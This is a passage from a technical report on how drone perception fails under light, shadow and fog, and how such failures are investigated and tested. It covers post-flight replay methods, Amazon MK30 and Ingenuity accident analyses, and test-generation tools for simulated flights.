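| Fog | 66% | 20% |
| Motion blur | 94% | 51% |

In fog, the monitor accepted a third of the unsafe sites, and with motion blur it rejected half of the safe ones. In every condition, landing at the chosen site was still safer on average than opening the parachute on the spot. A more cautious monitor rejected 90% of the unsafe sites in unaltered images, but it also rejected 19% of the safe ones, and the average hazard of the final choice rose slightly. Rejecting too many sites can force the drone to use a worse one or the parachute.

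Amazon's MK30 uses a similar fallback. According to FLYING, unexpected weather, obstacles or air traffic can trigger a "safe contingent landing", in which the drone uses its onboard perception system to find a clear spot. Amazon's test of this function in Pendleton, Oregon, on 21 February 2025 ended in an accident, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025).

Amazon's staff had deliberately placed a cart in the delivery area. While the MK30 hovered there, an employee flew another drone above it. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, but hit the cart and came to rest beside it. It then made an unplanned climb straight up, began to oscillate and fell to the ground. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control.

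The drone had correctly detected the aircraft above it, but to descend safely it also had to avoid the cart below. The report does not explain the second ascent, or whether the sensors missed the cart, the software detected it too late, or the drone gave priority to avoiding the other aircraft. The sky was clear, visibility was 10 miles (16 km), and Amazon reported no mechanical failure before the accident. The NTSB did not visit the site, and its account of the flight comes from Amazon. A safe descent also requires a correct height estimate, which two other MK30s lacked when they crashed in Pendleton in December 2024.

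### After track loss

A drone that loses its target can coast (continue towards the target's predicted position), search for the target, or stop. Coasting suits short occlusions and steadily moving targets. In the earlier example of a cyclist who braked under a tree, the prediction was off by 1 m after one second, 4 m after two and 8 m after three. The tracker's smaller search window reached only 3.6 m from its centre, so coasting became unreliable after about two seconds. A coasting drone also has to keep checking for obstacles, because the predicted route of a person on the ground may lead it into a tree.

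If the drone stops, the place where the target disappeared stays in view. From 30 m up, the example camera covers about 19 m on either side of its centre, so a cyclist who continues at 4 m/s leaves the picture in just under five seconds. A drone that measures its position relative to the target, like Saviolo and Loianno's, needs another position reference to hover once the target is lost.

To search for a lost cyclist, the drone can climb from 30 to 60 m, which doubles the width of ground in view but halves the bicycle's length in the image from 60 to 30 pixels. The area to search grows quickly. After ten seconds, a cyclist riding at up to 4 m/s could be anywhere within 40 m of where the drone lost them, an area of about 5,000 m². With one other cyclist per 100 m², as assumed earlier, that area would contain about 50 other cyclists.

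A drone filming this cyclist could therefore coast for up to two seconds, then stop and search from there, climbing only if the space above is clear. The operator should confirm the target before the drone starts following again. In a search for a missing person, the drone should also save the last confirmed position so a ground team can start there. The two-second limit comes from geometry, not flight trials, and would change with the drone's height and the target's speed. The sequence starts only if the tracker reports the loss.

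## Finding the cause after a flight

A drone that stops beside a shadow has not necessarily stopped because of it. To establish a cause, an investigator has to show that the software would have behaved differently if one condition had changed. The work has eight steps:

1. Preserve the data.
2. Align the clocks of the different recordings.
3. Rebuild the flight path and the position of the sun.
4. Find the first wrong output in the perception chain.
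5. Replay the flight, which means running the recorded sensor data through the perception software again.
6. Change one factor at a time and repeat the replay.
7. Fly the route again in matched conditions.
8. State how confident each part of the conclusion is.

### Preserving the data

Evidence of what caused an error can disappear soon after a flight. Some drones overwrite old logs when their storage fills up, an update can replace the software that made the error, and wiping a lens removes dirt that may have caused it. Before anyone flies the drone again, the investigator should photograph the lenses and copy the flight log, any stored images, the settings, the camera calibration and the exact software, including its trained networks. A photograph of the site taken within a few minutes of the flight also records where the shadows lay.

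Flight logs mostly contain numbers. *UAV-SEAD* (Kabaoglu and Sariel, 2026) covers 1,396 logs, with more than 52 hours of flight, from quadrotors running the PX4 autopilot. Its list of data available from the autopilot's logs includes acceleration, speed, rotation, GPS position, altitude, distance readings, battery voltage, motor outputs, optical flow, visual odometry and the combined position estimate, but not camera images. On these drones, a separate computer or flow sensor processes the images and sends the autopilot only the result. An investigator can therefore use the log to find a jump in a motion estimate, but not to see what was in the image at the time.

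Whether any images remain after a flight depends on the computer that processed them. One reason to discard images is the space they take up. Six cameras that each take 30 uncompressed 640 by 480 greyscale images a second produce about 55 MB a second, or 66 GB in a 20-minute flight. A drone could instead keep only the last 30 seconds (1.7 GB) and save them permanently whenever it brakes hard or a runtime monitor raises an alarm. It could also log a few numbers for every image, such as exposure time, gain, average brightness, the number of tracked features and the match score. Five such numbers per image add less than 1 MB per flight for one camera.

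Video from a filming camera helps reconstruct the scene, but it is a poor substitute for the navigation images. The filming camera has a different lens, exposure and viewpoint, so the perception software may handle its video correctly even though it failed on the navigation images.

### Aligning clocks and rebuilding the flight

An autopilot usually counts time from when it is switched on, while a camera may have its own clock and GPS supplies universal time. If two recordings are offset by 0.2 s, a drone flying at 10 m/s will appear 2 m from its true position along its path, enough to put it on the wrong side of a shadow's edge. The investigator can align the recordings by matching a sharp turn in the gyroscope data to the same turn in the images. Matching a second turn late in the flight shows whether the clocks ran at different rates. PX4 also lets users set a delay for each sensor, so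 the investigator needs those settings to avoid correcting the same delay twice.

The drone's position and orientation show where each camera pointed. The date, time and coordinates give the direction of the sun, which shows whether it was in a camera's view and where shadows fell. On level ground, an object of height *H* casts a shadow of length

L = H/tan(e)

where *e* is the sun's angle above the horizon. If the suspected error lies in visual-inertial odometry, the position in the log may itself be wrong. The investigator then has to reconstruct the path from GPS or from landmarks in the images.

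### Finding the first wrong output

The next step is to follow the perception chain from image to flight decision and compare each output with the real scene. A planner that stops in front of a map cell marked as occupied is working correctly, even if the space is actually free. The mapping step may also have worked correctly if it received five false distances in a row. The depth image is then the first wrong output, and the search for a cause starts there.

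Some strange flights involve no perception error. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to search the PX4 and ArduPilot code for logic flaws and confirmed 105 previously unknown ones. One PX4 flaw appears when an operator changes the stored altitude of the home position during a flight. The drone keeps flying towards the old target height, but the software uses the new one to check whether it has arrived. The drone can then linger near a waypoint indefinitely, and an onlooker might blame a nearby shadow. The logged commands and mode changes should reveal such a case before anyone examines an image.

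### A sudden stop in an open field

In this invented example, a drone flies north-west across a mown field at 5 m/s and a height of 3 m. A neural network estimates distance from a single forward camera. In the middle of the field the drone brakes hard and hovers, although nothing is in front of it. A tree 10 m tall stands to the south-west. The sun is behind the tree, 20 degrees above the horizon, so the tree casts a shadow 27 m long across the drone's path.

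The sun was 90 degrees to the left of the flight direction, so it was not in the forward camera's view. The log shows that the planner stopped because the map contained an obstacle 6 m ahead. The saved depth images were correct until the drone approached the shadow, then five in a row showed a false object at that distance. The network may have treated the shadow's edge as the foot of a solid object. Van Dijk and de Croon's pasted shapes suggest this is possible. The network may also have reacted to the rise in the camera's exposure as the shadow filled more of the picture.

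The investigator first replays the flight unchanged, which should reproduce the false obstacle. If it does not, the replay may differ from the flight in timing, dropped images or software version, and the edited replays will be weak evidence of the cause. Because processing times vary slightly, the investigator runs each version 20 times.

| Replay | Runs with the false obstacle |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19 of 20 |
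| Shadow lightened | 2 of 20 |
| Equal patch of sunlit grass lightened | 19 of 20 |
| Steps in exposure evened out | 18 of 20 |
| Map filter requires six consecutive detections instead of three | 0 of 20 |

The investigator lightens the shadow by multiplying the brightness of its pixels until it matches the surrounding grass. The false obstacle then nearly always disappears, which is good evidence that the shadow contributed to this error. Lightening a patch of sunlit grass has no such effect, so the editing alone does not explain the change. The result does not show whether the network reacted to the shadow's edge or its dark interior. Another replay with the edge blurred and the interior left dark could show which.

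If the software still detects the obstacle after an investigator lightens the shadow in the recorded image, the shadow may still be the cause, because lightening cannot restore texture lost in the dark. On a drone with stereo cameras, the investigator would also have to edit both images in exactly the same way, because any mismatch could create a false distance.

The investigator tests the exposure by rescaling the images to a constant average brightness. The obstacle remains in 18 runs, so the abrupt changes in brightness probably mattered little. A different camera setting might still have changed the result, because rescaling a finished image does not reproduce the extra light and blur of a longer exposure.

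The stricter map filter removes the false obstacle every time because it requires six detections in a row, and the false distances lasted for only five images. The filter would therefore have prevented the stop, but this result does not explain why the distances were wrong or show that the new setting is safe. With the detection rates assumed in the earlier filter example, six detections in a row would occur 74% of the time for a wall but only 0.4% of the time for a thin cable. The drone would also fly another half a metre before it accepted a real obstacle.

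Changing one factor at a time can mislead when causes combine. If the error requires both a shadow and a jump in exposure, removing either one prevents it, and each looks like the sole cause. If either one is enough to cause the error, it still occurs when only one is removed, and both look harmless. The investigator should also run a replay with both removed.

A replay is also valid only until a command differs from the one given in the original flight. After that, the images still come from the path the drone originally flew, as they do in tracker tests on recorded video.

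### Flying the route again

Replay shows how the software handles one recording, but it takes a new flight to show whether the error happens again. The drone should have the same software and fly at the same height, speed and heading, on a day with a similar sky and at nearly the same time of year. If the sun sinks by 9 degrees an hour, it stays within 2 degrees of its elevation on the first flight for only about 13 minutes before and after the moment when the two match. Over those 26 minutes or so, the tree's shadow grows from 25 to 31 m.

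The drone can alternate between the original line and a parallel one in full sun, so that a gradual change in the light affects both. Suppose it stops on 7 of 10 passes through the shadow and on none of 10 in the sun. If the shadow made no difference, all seven stops would fall on the shaded line only about once in 650 such tests. The two lines may also differ in other ways, such as the height of the grass. Repeating the original line under cloud would check whether such a difference caused the stops.

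The investigator can then state how confident they are in each part of the explanation. The log shows that the software reported an obstacle where there was none. The replays and flights together make it very likely that the shadow contributed. The network may have mistaken the shadow's edge for the foot of an object, but this is only a possibility until someone tests the edge separately.

### Heat maps and written explanations

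A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. One way to make one is to cover small patches of the image in turn and measure how far the network's score falls. In the field example, a bright band on the map along the shadow's edge would be a good reason to test the edge next, but it would not show whether the network reacted to the darkness, the line, or a strip of longer grass in the same place.

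Many heat maps are coarse. If a map has 20 columns for an image 640 pixels wide, each column covers 32 pixels, and a thin post can share a cell with the edge of a shadow. Some methods mainly highlight strong edges, whatever the network has learned. The investigator can check for this by replacing the network's learned values with random ones and making the map again. If the map barely changes, it is poor evidence about the cause of the error.

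Language models can turn flight data into readable reports, but they can also give a cause that nobody has tested. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TGTV*, criticise earlier systems that let a model explain an anomaly without tying the explanation to measurements. Their system labels each piece of evidence with an identifier that the model must cite in its diagnosis. Readers can then check whether a sensor value changed at the time given in the diagnosis.

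Citing a log entry supports an observation, but not necessarily an explanation of its cause. For example, the entry may prove that a drone slowed down at 4:32 pm, but not that a shadow was the reason. If the evidence contains no images, a language model's account of what the camera recorded is only a guess.

### Software that analyses flight logs

Investigators can rarely identify a visual cause from telemetry, the measurements a drone records or transmits in flight, because different visual problems leave similar traces. Kabaoglu and Sariel sort errors in a drone's estimated position and motion into four classes: mechanical and electrical, external position, global position (mainly GPS) and altitude. The external position class includes errors in visual odometry and optical flow. Poor light, fast manoeuvres, too much height, faulty software and a failed sensor can each cause these errors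 and make the reported position jump.

Other measurements can rule out some of these causes. If the gyroscope shows that the drone was barely turning, a fast turn was not the cause, and darkness is unlikely if the drone was outdoors at noon. But a plain floor, a deep shadow and a dirty lens may all look the same in the log.

The UAV-SEAD collection is useful for training software to detect errors in real flights because it contains no artificial faults. It is less useful for finding the first wrong output, because its labels mark periods that contain an error and are not meant to give the exact start or end. Most of the flights also took place indoors, so they include few examples of moving sunlight and tree shadows.

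Wang and colleagues' system is also designed to identify the fault. One part predicts how the telemetry should continue, and another is an autoencoder, like the one in Superialist. A large error in either raises an alarm. The software then estimates how much each sensor and time period contributed to the alarm and passes the results to the language model. On flights it had not been trained on, the system reached a recall of 94.3% for whole-flight diagnoses and an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.944.

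These results come from ALFA, a public dataset of fixed-wing flights with engine and control-surface faults. These faults show directly in the telemetry, but a misread shadow may appear only as an ordinary command to brake. The sensor that contributes most to an alarm may also be responding to the fault rather than causing it. For example, if a false speed estimate makes the autopilot tilt the drone, the motor outputs change sharply even though the motors are working.

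In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang and colleagues also tested the log analyser, which uses a language model to check whether a log fits a specific suspected flaw. They ran it on 50 logs from simulated flights, half of them with a flaw. They compared it with a version that received no suspected flaw and with Dronlomaly, an older program that looks for unusual speeds and accelerations.

| Method | Flaws found, out of 25 | False alarms, out of 25 normal logs | F1 score |
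|---|---|---|---|
| Analyser given a suspected flaw | 19 | 3 | 0.81 |
| Analyser without a suspected flaw | 18 | 11 | 0.67 |
| Dronlomaly | 4 | 15 | 0.18 |

Giving the analyser a specific suspicion barely increased the number of flaws it found, but prevented most of the false alarms. An investigator can therefore give it several rival explanations for the same log, such as a mode change, a GPS error and a faulty distance reading. Asking only about the favoured explanation is risky, because the analyser still accepted a wrong explanation in 3 of the 25 normal logs.

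The test probably makes the analyser look better than it is, because the logs with flaws came from candidates that the same system had already reported and the researchers had confirmed. The test also covered little about perception. Of the 428 possible flaws the system proposed, the researchers set aside 235 because the simulator could not test them without specific hardware, such as video equipment or camera mounts. The analyser may therefore help to rule out a software fault, but the test provides no evidence that it can recognise an error caused by light.

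### Ingenuity's last flight

Investigators can learn a lot about an accident from little data, as they did with NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity. On 18 January 2024, during its 72nd flight, the helicopter climbed to 12 m, hovered and began to descend after 19 seconds. NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reports that about 20 seconds after take-off, the navigation system could no longer find enough features on the ground to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the surface and had stopped communicating. Images that arrived six days later showed severe damage to its rotor blades.

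The loss of features came before the hard landing, which fits a navigation error. The helicopter was designed to land at a sideways speed of no more than about 0.5 m/s. If it had relied on its inertial sensors for the last 12 seconds, an acceleration error of 0.04 m/s² would have produced a speed error of about 0.5 m/s.

Trouble on the two previous flights also points to the bland terrain as the cause. According to SpaceNews, the navigation system had begun to struggle on Flight 70, and on Flight 71 it triggered an emergency landing at a sideways speed of about 2.5 m/s. The marks in the sand after Flight 72 also suggested a fast sideways landing. Ingenuity had reached an area of sand ripples with few rocks, but the ripples were also steep, so these flights don't show how much of the trouble came from the slope and how much from the missing texture.

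Project officials first thought Ingenuity's blades had hit the ground. They later found that all four had broken about a third of the way from the tip, and a structural analysis suggested that bending during the hard landing had snapped them. Håvard Grip, the helicopter's first pilot, said that fatigue or unnoticed damage from Flight 71 might instead have broken the blades just before touchdown.

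NASA JPL therefore calls the lack of surface texture the most likely cause, though it says other scenarios also fit the data. It does not blame poor light. In December 2024 it promised a full technical report within weeks. Flaherty's *NASA report on Ingenuity rotorcraft's failure on Mars* describes the accident report as published, but the findings it gives match JPL's announcement, so it is weak evidence that the technical report appeared. The announcement does not include the navigation images or measurements that an outside researcher would need to replay the failure.

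### Two drones and a crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The table compares their flight data, taken from copies of the NTSB's factual reports in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* and *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA*. Heights are above the ground.

| | First drone | Second drone |
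|---|---|---|
| Left the delivery centre | 09:47:24 | 09:56:25 |
| Turned east | 09:48:08 | 09:57:30 |
| Last data | 09:49:03 | 09:58:08 |
| Last recorded height | about 61 m | about 18 m |
| Last recorded position | about 46 m west of the crane | about 49 m east of the crane |

The first drone was still at its planned height when the data stopped, so the data show no attempt to avoid the crane up to that point. FLYING gives the MK30's top cruising speed as 73 mph (33 m/s). At that speed, the drone would have reached the crane 1.4 seconds later, so the data cannot rule out a late attempt. The crane operator estimated that both drones hit the boom at a height of 46 to 50 m, well below the first drone's last recorded height. A late descent or an error in either the recorded height or the operator's estimate could explain the difference.

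The second drone lost about 43 m of height in its last four seconds, and a falling drone can lose that much in three. The second drone was flying east, and the data ended east of the crane, so at least the last part of the descent probably came after the impact. The published track does not show whether the drone had begun to descend before it hit the boom.

Poor light is an unlikely cause, though glare can't be ruled out from the records. Both accidents happened in daylight, with no cloud ceiling and 10 miles (16 km) of visibility. Based on the time and place, the sun was about 40 degrees above the horizon in the south-east, more than 50 degrees away from the direction of a drone flying due east. A forward camera with a view of 45 degrees to either side would not have captured the sun, but sunlight striking the lens from outside that view could still have caused flare.

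The operator's maps probably did not help either. Amazon's ground crew had checked the area for obstacles from a rooftop at about 6:58 am and found none. According to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*, the crane went up between 7:30 and 8:00 am, and the next check was due around midday. The crane reached about 60 m, almost exactly the planned height of the route.

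Both drones were the same type, flew the same route and hit the same crane in nearly the same light. The second crash makes a random fault in one aircraft less likely, but because the flights shared all these conditions, they do not show which of them mattered. The second drone left more than seven minutes after the first had crashed, so pausing flights as soon as a drone stopped transmitting might have prevented the second collision.

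The factual reports contain no camera images, distance estimates, detections, planner decisions or probable cause. As with the cable strikes, it is unclear whether the drones failed to detect the crane or detected it but did not avoid it. The crane had a lattice extension, an open framework that is harder to detect than a solid boom, but the reports do not show which part the drones hit.

### The December 2024 crashes

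Two other MK30s crashed four minutes apart on 16 December 2024 at Amazon's test site in Pendleton, Oregon. According to DroneXL, which retells a Bloomberg article, their software cut power to the propellers when one drone was 217 feet (66 m) up and the other 183 feet (56 m). Bloomberg reported that a software update had made their lidar sensors more prone to errors in rain, and that false readings in light rain led the software to register the drones as having landed.

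FLYING contradicts part of this account, reporting that there was no rain in the area that day according to the NTSB's final report. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a summary of the NTSB's record of one of the crashes, gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, which led to a loss of engine power. The probable-cause statement does not mention rain. The summary lists daylight and visual weather conditions, but "visual" depends on visibility and cloud, so it does not rule out light rain.

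The software update is therefore a better-supported explanation than the rain. The rain explanation looks stronger than it is because several sources repeat it. OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, presents it as fact and attributes the incident to an "AI malfunction". Futurism's *Droning On* and DroneXL both rely on Bloomberg, so neither adds an independent observation of the weather. Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting misleading.

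The crash could also have required both rain and the update, if the new software failed only when the lidar received echoes from raindrops. Amazon could test the update by running the recorded lidar data through the old and new software. If only the new version detected a landing, the update was necessary for the crash. If the update also changed how the lidar recorded echoes, Amazon would have to fly both versions. To test whether rain was necessary too, Amazon could fly the new version in dry air and then under a water spray, with the automatic shutdown disabled.

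The dispute also concerns sensors that Amazon had removed. DroneXL reports that the earlier MK27 had a lidar and two switches that closed when the drone touched the ground, and that two of the three had to indicate a landing before the software registered one. Under that rule, a false lidar reading alone could not have shut down the propellers. Amazon objected to claims that the older system would have prevented the accident. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that the company later added multiple sensor inputs to prevent crashes caused by a false lidar reading, but declined to explain how the inputs work. None of these accounts suggests that light or shadow contributed.

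### Why accident records cannot give a rate

Public records do not give the number of lighting-related errors or the number of flights or flight hours in each kind of light, so they cannot be used to calculate an error rate. Many entries are also too short to identify a cause. The AAIB's records for December 2025 and January 2026 include a DJI M30T that hit an "unsighted power line" during a night search for a missing person. The pilot was flying manually after cancelling an automatic return. Darkness may have hidden the line, but thin wires are also hard to detect by day. In the only other entry, a DJI M30 "was inadvertently flown into a tree", with no mention of the light.

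Longer reports can also leave unclear whether the sensors missed an obstacle or the planner failed to respond to it. The NTSB's five-page final report on the Pendleton collision of February 2025, in which an MK30 drone hit a cart, classifies the accident as a collision with terrain or an object, a category that covers both possibilities.

Many errors go unrecorded. A false obstacle usually causes only a needless stop, and a drone that avoids a branch by luck leaves nothing to report. Investigators may also decline a case, as the NTSB did with the Waco cable strike. NASA ASRS, the US system for voluntary aviation safety reports, warns that its reports are not a random sample of all similar events. A new reporting campaign or a well-publicised crash could increase the number of reports even if errors did not become more common.

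Even a complete list of collisions would not show whether drones collide more often at night without data on how many hours they fly by day and by night. Suppose 12 of 100 drone collisions happened at night. If 5% of flight hours were at night, the collision rate per hour was about 2.6 times the daytime rate, but if 20% were at night, it was about half the daytime rate. Pilots may also fly more slowly or choose simpler routes at night, so the correct rate would still not isolate the effect of darkness on the drone's perception.

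## Testing perception in simulation, on altered images and in flight

Replaying a flight shows how the software handles conditions the drone has already flown in. Before a drone enters service, its developer also has to test new combinations of light, terrain and speed. Altered images and simulated flights cover many combinations cheaply, and real flights show whether the results hold outdoors.

### From operating conditions to a test grid

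A drone's operating conditions are the range of light, weather, terrain and speed in which its maker claims it is safe, such as "daylight, dry weather, up to 8 m/s". To turn this range into specific tests, the tester splits it into separate conditions and chooses a few values for each, including the ends of the range. This illustrative grid has seven conditions with two values each.

| Condition | First value | Second value |
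|---|---|---|
| Sun height | low (15 degrees) | high (50 degrees) |
| Sun direction | ahead of the drone | behind the drone |
| Shadow contrast | strong (shade keeps 20% of the brightness) | weak (shade keeps 60%) |
| Light | steady | sudden drop of four stops |
| Occlusion of the target | 0.5 s | 2 s |
| Background | grass | trees |
| Speed | 3 m/s | 8 m/s |

These values allow 2⁷, or 128, combinations. Three values per condition would allow 3⁷, or 2,187. If the tester runs each combination ten times at three minutes a run, 128 combinations take 64 hours and 2,187 take more than six weeks.

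Many failures need only one or two conditions, such as a low sun and a camera facing it, so a tester can choose a small set of tests that includes every pair of values at least once. The grid has 84 such pairs, and these eight tests include each pair exactly twice.

| Test | Sun height | Sun direction | Shadows | Light | Occlusion | Background | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | ahead | strong | steady | 0.5 s | grass | 3 m/s |
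| 2 | low | ahead | strong | sudden drop | 2 s | trees | 8 m/s |
| 3 | low | behind | weak | steady | 0.5 s | trees | 8 m/s |
| 4 | low | behind | weak | sudden drop | 2 s | grass | 3 m/s |
| 5 | high | ahead | weak | steady | 2 s | grass | 8 m/s |
| 6 | high | ahead | weak | sudden drop | 0.5 s | trees | 3 m/s |
| 7 | high | behind | strong | steady | 2 s | trees | 3 m/s |
| 8 | high | behind | strong | sudden drop | 0.5 s | grass | 8 m/s |

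If the drone fails only tests 1 and 2, the cause could be either the low sun ahead of it or the long, dark shadows, since both tests combine the two. A ninth test with a low sun ahead and weak shadows would help separate these causes.

The eight tests also miss some combinations of three values, such as a low sun, steady light and a two-second occlusion. A tracker that loses a cyclist behind a long hedge on a clear evening could therefore pass them all. Sixteen tests are enough to cover every combination of three values in this grid. The tester can also add combinations that have caused trouble before.

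Some combinations of conditions are impossible, and others occur only at certain times of year. Thick cloud removes strong shadows and a clear sun direction. In London, the sun reaches 50 degrees above the horizon only between about late April and late August, so a team that starts in autumn has to simulate the high sun or wait for spring.

Testing at only two values can leave a wide gap between them. One remedy is to treat each value as a range, as Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) did for obstacle layouts in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*. They divided features such as size, rotation and the width of the passage between obstacles into categories. Their program picked a category for each feature, then a random measurement within it. This kept common layouts from crowding out rare ones.

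### Tests on altered images

An altered-image test changes one property of a recorded image and runs the perception software on both versions. The objects don't move, so the original labels remain valid, and any difference in the output comes from the change.

Testers usually apply the change in steps to find the level at which errors begin. Software may, for example, cope with a shadow that halves the ground's brightness but fail when the shadow cuts it to a third. Testers can then compare this threshold with measurements from the places where the drone will fly.

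Testers can also use unlabelled images by setting rules for how the output may change when an image is altered, a method called metamorphic testing. One rule is that adding a ground shadow must not add an obstacle. Suppose a tester paints a shadow onto 1,000 images of open ground, and the software breaks the rule in 31 of them by reporting a new obstacle. In 3 others, it no longer reports an obstacle that it reported in the original, which shows that editing an image can also shift a borderline result in the other direction.

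Software that never reports an obstacle would always pass this rule, so testers also need an opposite rule, such as requiring the software to report an additional obstacle when they add a solid post. Rules about distance need a tolerance. For example, dimming an image by a quarter must not change the estimated distance to a wall by more than 5%.

Most altered-image tests treat each image separately. *Angle Robustness Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Navigation in GNSS-Denied Scenarios* (2024) describes a test in which errors carry over from one image to the next. The test system captures an aerial view from Google Earth, adds a disturbance such as rain, snow, fog, extra brightness or a blanked-out patch, and gives the result to a navigation network. The network chooses a heading, the simulated drone moves 30 m, and the system captures the next view from the new position, so a wrong heading changes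 every later image.

### A fog test with ten levels

*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) shows why tests need more than two levels of severity. It tested a detector that finds drones in video from a camera on the ground, so the results don't measure perception from a drone's onboard camera, but the method would also suit one.

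The researchers calculated each foggy pixel as

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = e^(−β·d)

Here *J* is the clear pixel value, *A* the brightness of the fog, *d* the distance, *β* the fog's density and *t* the share of the original contrast that remains. The researchers raised *β* from 0.05 to 0.14 in ten equal steps. They trained one copy of the detector YOLOv5m on clear images and another on an equal mix of clear and foggy ones. Each score combines precision and recall over several overlap thresholds and is averaged over three training runs.

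| Fog level | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images |
|---|---|---|
| No fog | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| 3 | 0.188 | 0.463 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| 7 | 0.047 | 0.314 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.093 |

The first detector lost about a third of its score in the lightest fog and nearly all of it by the middle of the scale. A test with only clear air and the heaviest fog would not have shown how early it fails. Training on fog helped at every fog level but lowered the score in clear conditions by 9.1%. The boxes that the detectors still drew in fog were about as accurate as in clear conditions, so the loss came mainly from missed drones and low confidence.

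Even the lightest fog, level 1, was dense. The videos had no distance measurements, so the researchers used a formula that assigns the largest distance, *d*, to the centre of the image, whatever is there. At level 1, this leaves about 11% of the contrast at the centre of an image 1,920 pixels wide and 28% at the centre of one 640 pixels wide, so the density of the fog at a given level depends on the video format.

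Most of the drones also appeared in the centre of the image, because operators had kept the camera pointed at them. When Levy Birkental and colleagues spread the fog evenly over the image, the first detector's scores were higher but followed a similar curve, falling from 0.492 at level 1 to 0.114 at level 10. The formula alone therefore probably did not cause the early loss. The study did not include real fog.

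### Why painted shadows can mislead

Fog can be added to an image with a standard formula, but a realistic shadow is harder to add because it depends on the shape of the ground and of every object it crosses. A real shadow bends where it climbs a kerb or a wall, and the blur of its edge has to match its distance from the object that casts it. A shadow painted over an area already in shade wrongly darkens it a second time.

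Painted shadows also have too little noise. Suppose a sunlit pixel collects 1,000 electrons with a read noise of 5 electrons, for a signal-to-noise ratio of 31. In real shade with 37% of the light, it would collect 370 electrons and the ratio would fall to 19. Multiplying the finished pixel value by 0.37 reduces the signal and the noise together, so the ratio stays at 31. A test with painted shadows may therefore underestimate how many objects the detector misses in shade. Other tests can overestimate false alarms, because an unnaturally sharp painted edge can produce false obstacles that a real shadow would not.

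A real shadow would also have made the camera change its exposure, which alters the rest of the image. Artificially darkened images have a similar weakness, and training on them barely helped Vinaykumar and Kamasani's detector in real night scenes.

A tester can compare how the software responds to real and painted shadows by photographing open ground, then photographing it again while a large board casts a shadow on it. The tester paints the same shadow onto the first photograph and runs the software on both shadowed images. If the responses differ, the painted shadows need improvement before the tester can rely on them.

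### Searching for failures in simulation

A simulator shows how the drone flies in response to a perception error, which altered images don't, but each simulated flight is slow to run. A scenario search saves time by using the results of earlier flights to choose which scene to simulate next, as GARL did for landing markers.

Since 2024, the Search-Based and Fuzz Testing workshop (SBFT) has run a competition for such programs, in which they test PX4 with its camera-based obstacle avoidance. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) describes the first edition, in which six tools competed with an existing one called Surrealist. Each tool could place up to four boxes along a planned route, choosing their size, position and rotation. The boxes had to stand on the ground, rise above the drone's flight height and leave a way through.

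The score depended on how close the drone came to a box. A flight earned 5 points for a distance below 0.25 m, 2 points below 1 m, 1 point below 1.5 m, and otherwise none. The organisers then calculated

test score = 10·p/(n²·m)

where *p* is the average number of points over repeated flights, *n* the number of boxes and *m* the average flight time in minutes. If a drone passes two boxes at 0.8 m in a four-minute flight, the test scores 1.25. The same pass with three boxes scores 0.56, because a simple scene that causes trouble is more useful to a developer. The organisers also deducted points for tests that produced nearly identical flight paths.

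The tools differed mainly in how they chose the next layout. CAMBA altered earlier layouts and learned from their flight logs. TUMB built a branching tree of layouts, adding a box at each level. DeepHyperion-UAV searched for failures unlike those it had already found.

*TGen-UQ at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition* (2025) describes a tool that balances promising layouts against untried ones. It combines trial-and-error learning with a rule called the upper confidence bound. In its usual form, the rule picks the option with the highest value of

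average score + c·√(ln N/n)

where *N* is the number of tests so far, *n* the number that used this option, and *c* sets how strongly the rule favours exploration. Suppose one type of layout has averaged 0.30 in 40 tests and another 0.20 in 4 tests. With *c* at 0.5, their values are 0.45 and 0.69, so the program tries the second type again despite its lower average.

### A neural network that predicts near misses

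Each simulated flight in the competition takes several minutes. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) reduces the number of these flights by screening layouts in a simpler simulator that uses the same path planner and runs about ten times faster.

Shrinah and colleagues replaced the simple simulator with a neural network that predicts how close the drone will come to a box. They trained it on 2,716 simulated flights past two randomly placed boxes. They called a flight critical if the drone came within 1.5 m of a box, as it did in 265 of these flights (about 10%). On each new route, their program generated many layouts and kept those with the smallest predicted distances. It then swapped in other layouts predicted to be critical if they made the set more varied, and simulated only the final set. Of 900 simulated flights on three routes, 375 (42%) were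 critical.

That comparison leaves out the flights used for training. With those flights included, the researchers ran 3,616 simulations and found 640 critical layouts, or 18%. The advantage grows each time a developer reuses the network, provided its predictions stay accurate. On new layouts from the training route, the predictions were off by about 0.5 m. On the three competition routes, the error ranged from 0.7 to 1.5 m, which is large compared with a limit of 1.5 m. The error was greatest where the route crossed the boxes' area more than once.

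The network can be reused because the program shifts and rotates each new route to match the one used in training. This works for the positions of boxes, but it would fail for light unless the program also rotated the position of the sun. A layout that is harmless on a northbound route may be dangerous on a westbound one in the evening, when the drone faces the sun.

### Failures that happen again

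Simulated flights vary slightly from run to run, so a near miss may not recur. The organisers of the first competition re-ran up to 20 of each tool's tests per route, five times each. Every tool produced confirmed failures on at least five of the six routes, but many of the re-run tests were not confirmed. Shrinah and colleagues recalculated the results and found that, of the 69 tests TUMB submitted for one route, 20 were checked and only 2 of those were critical.

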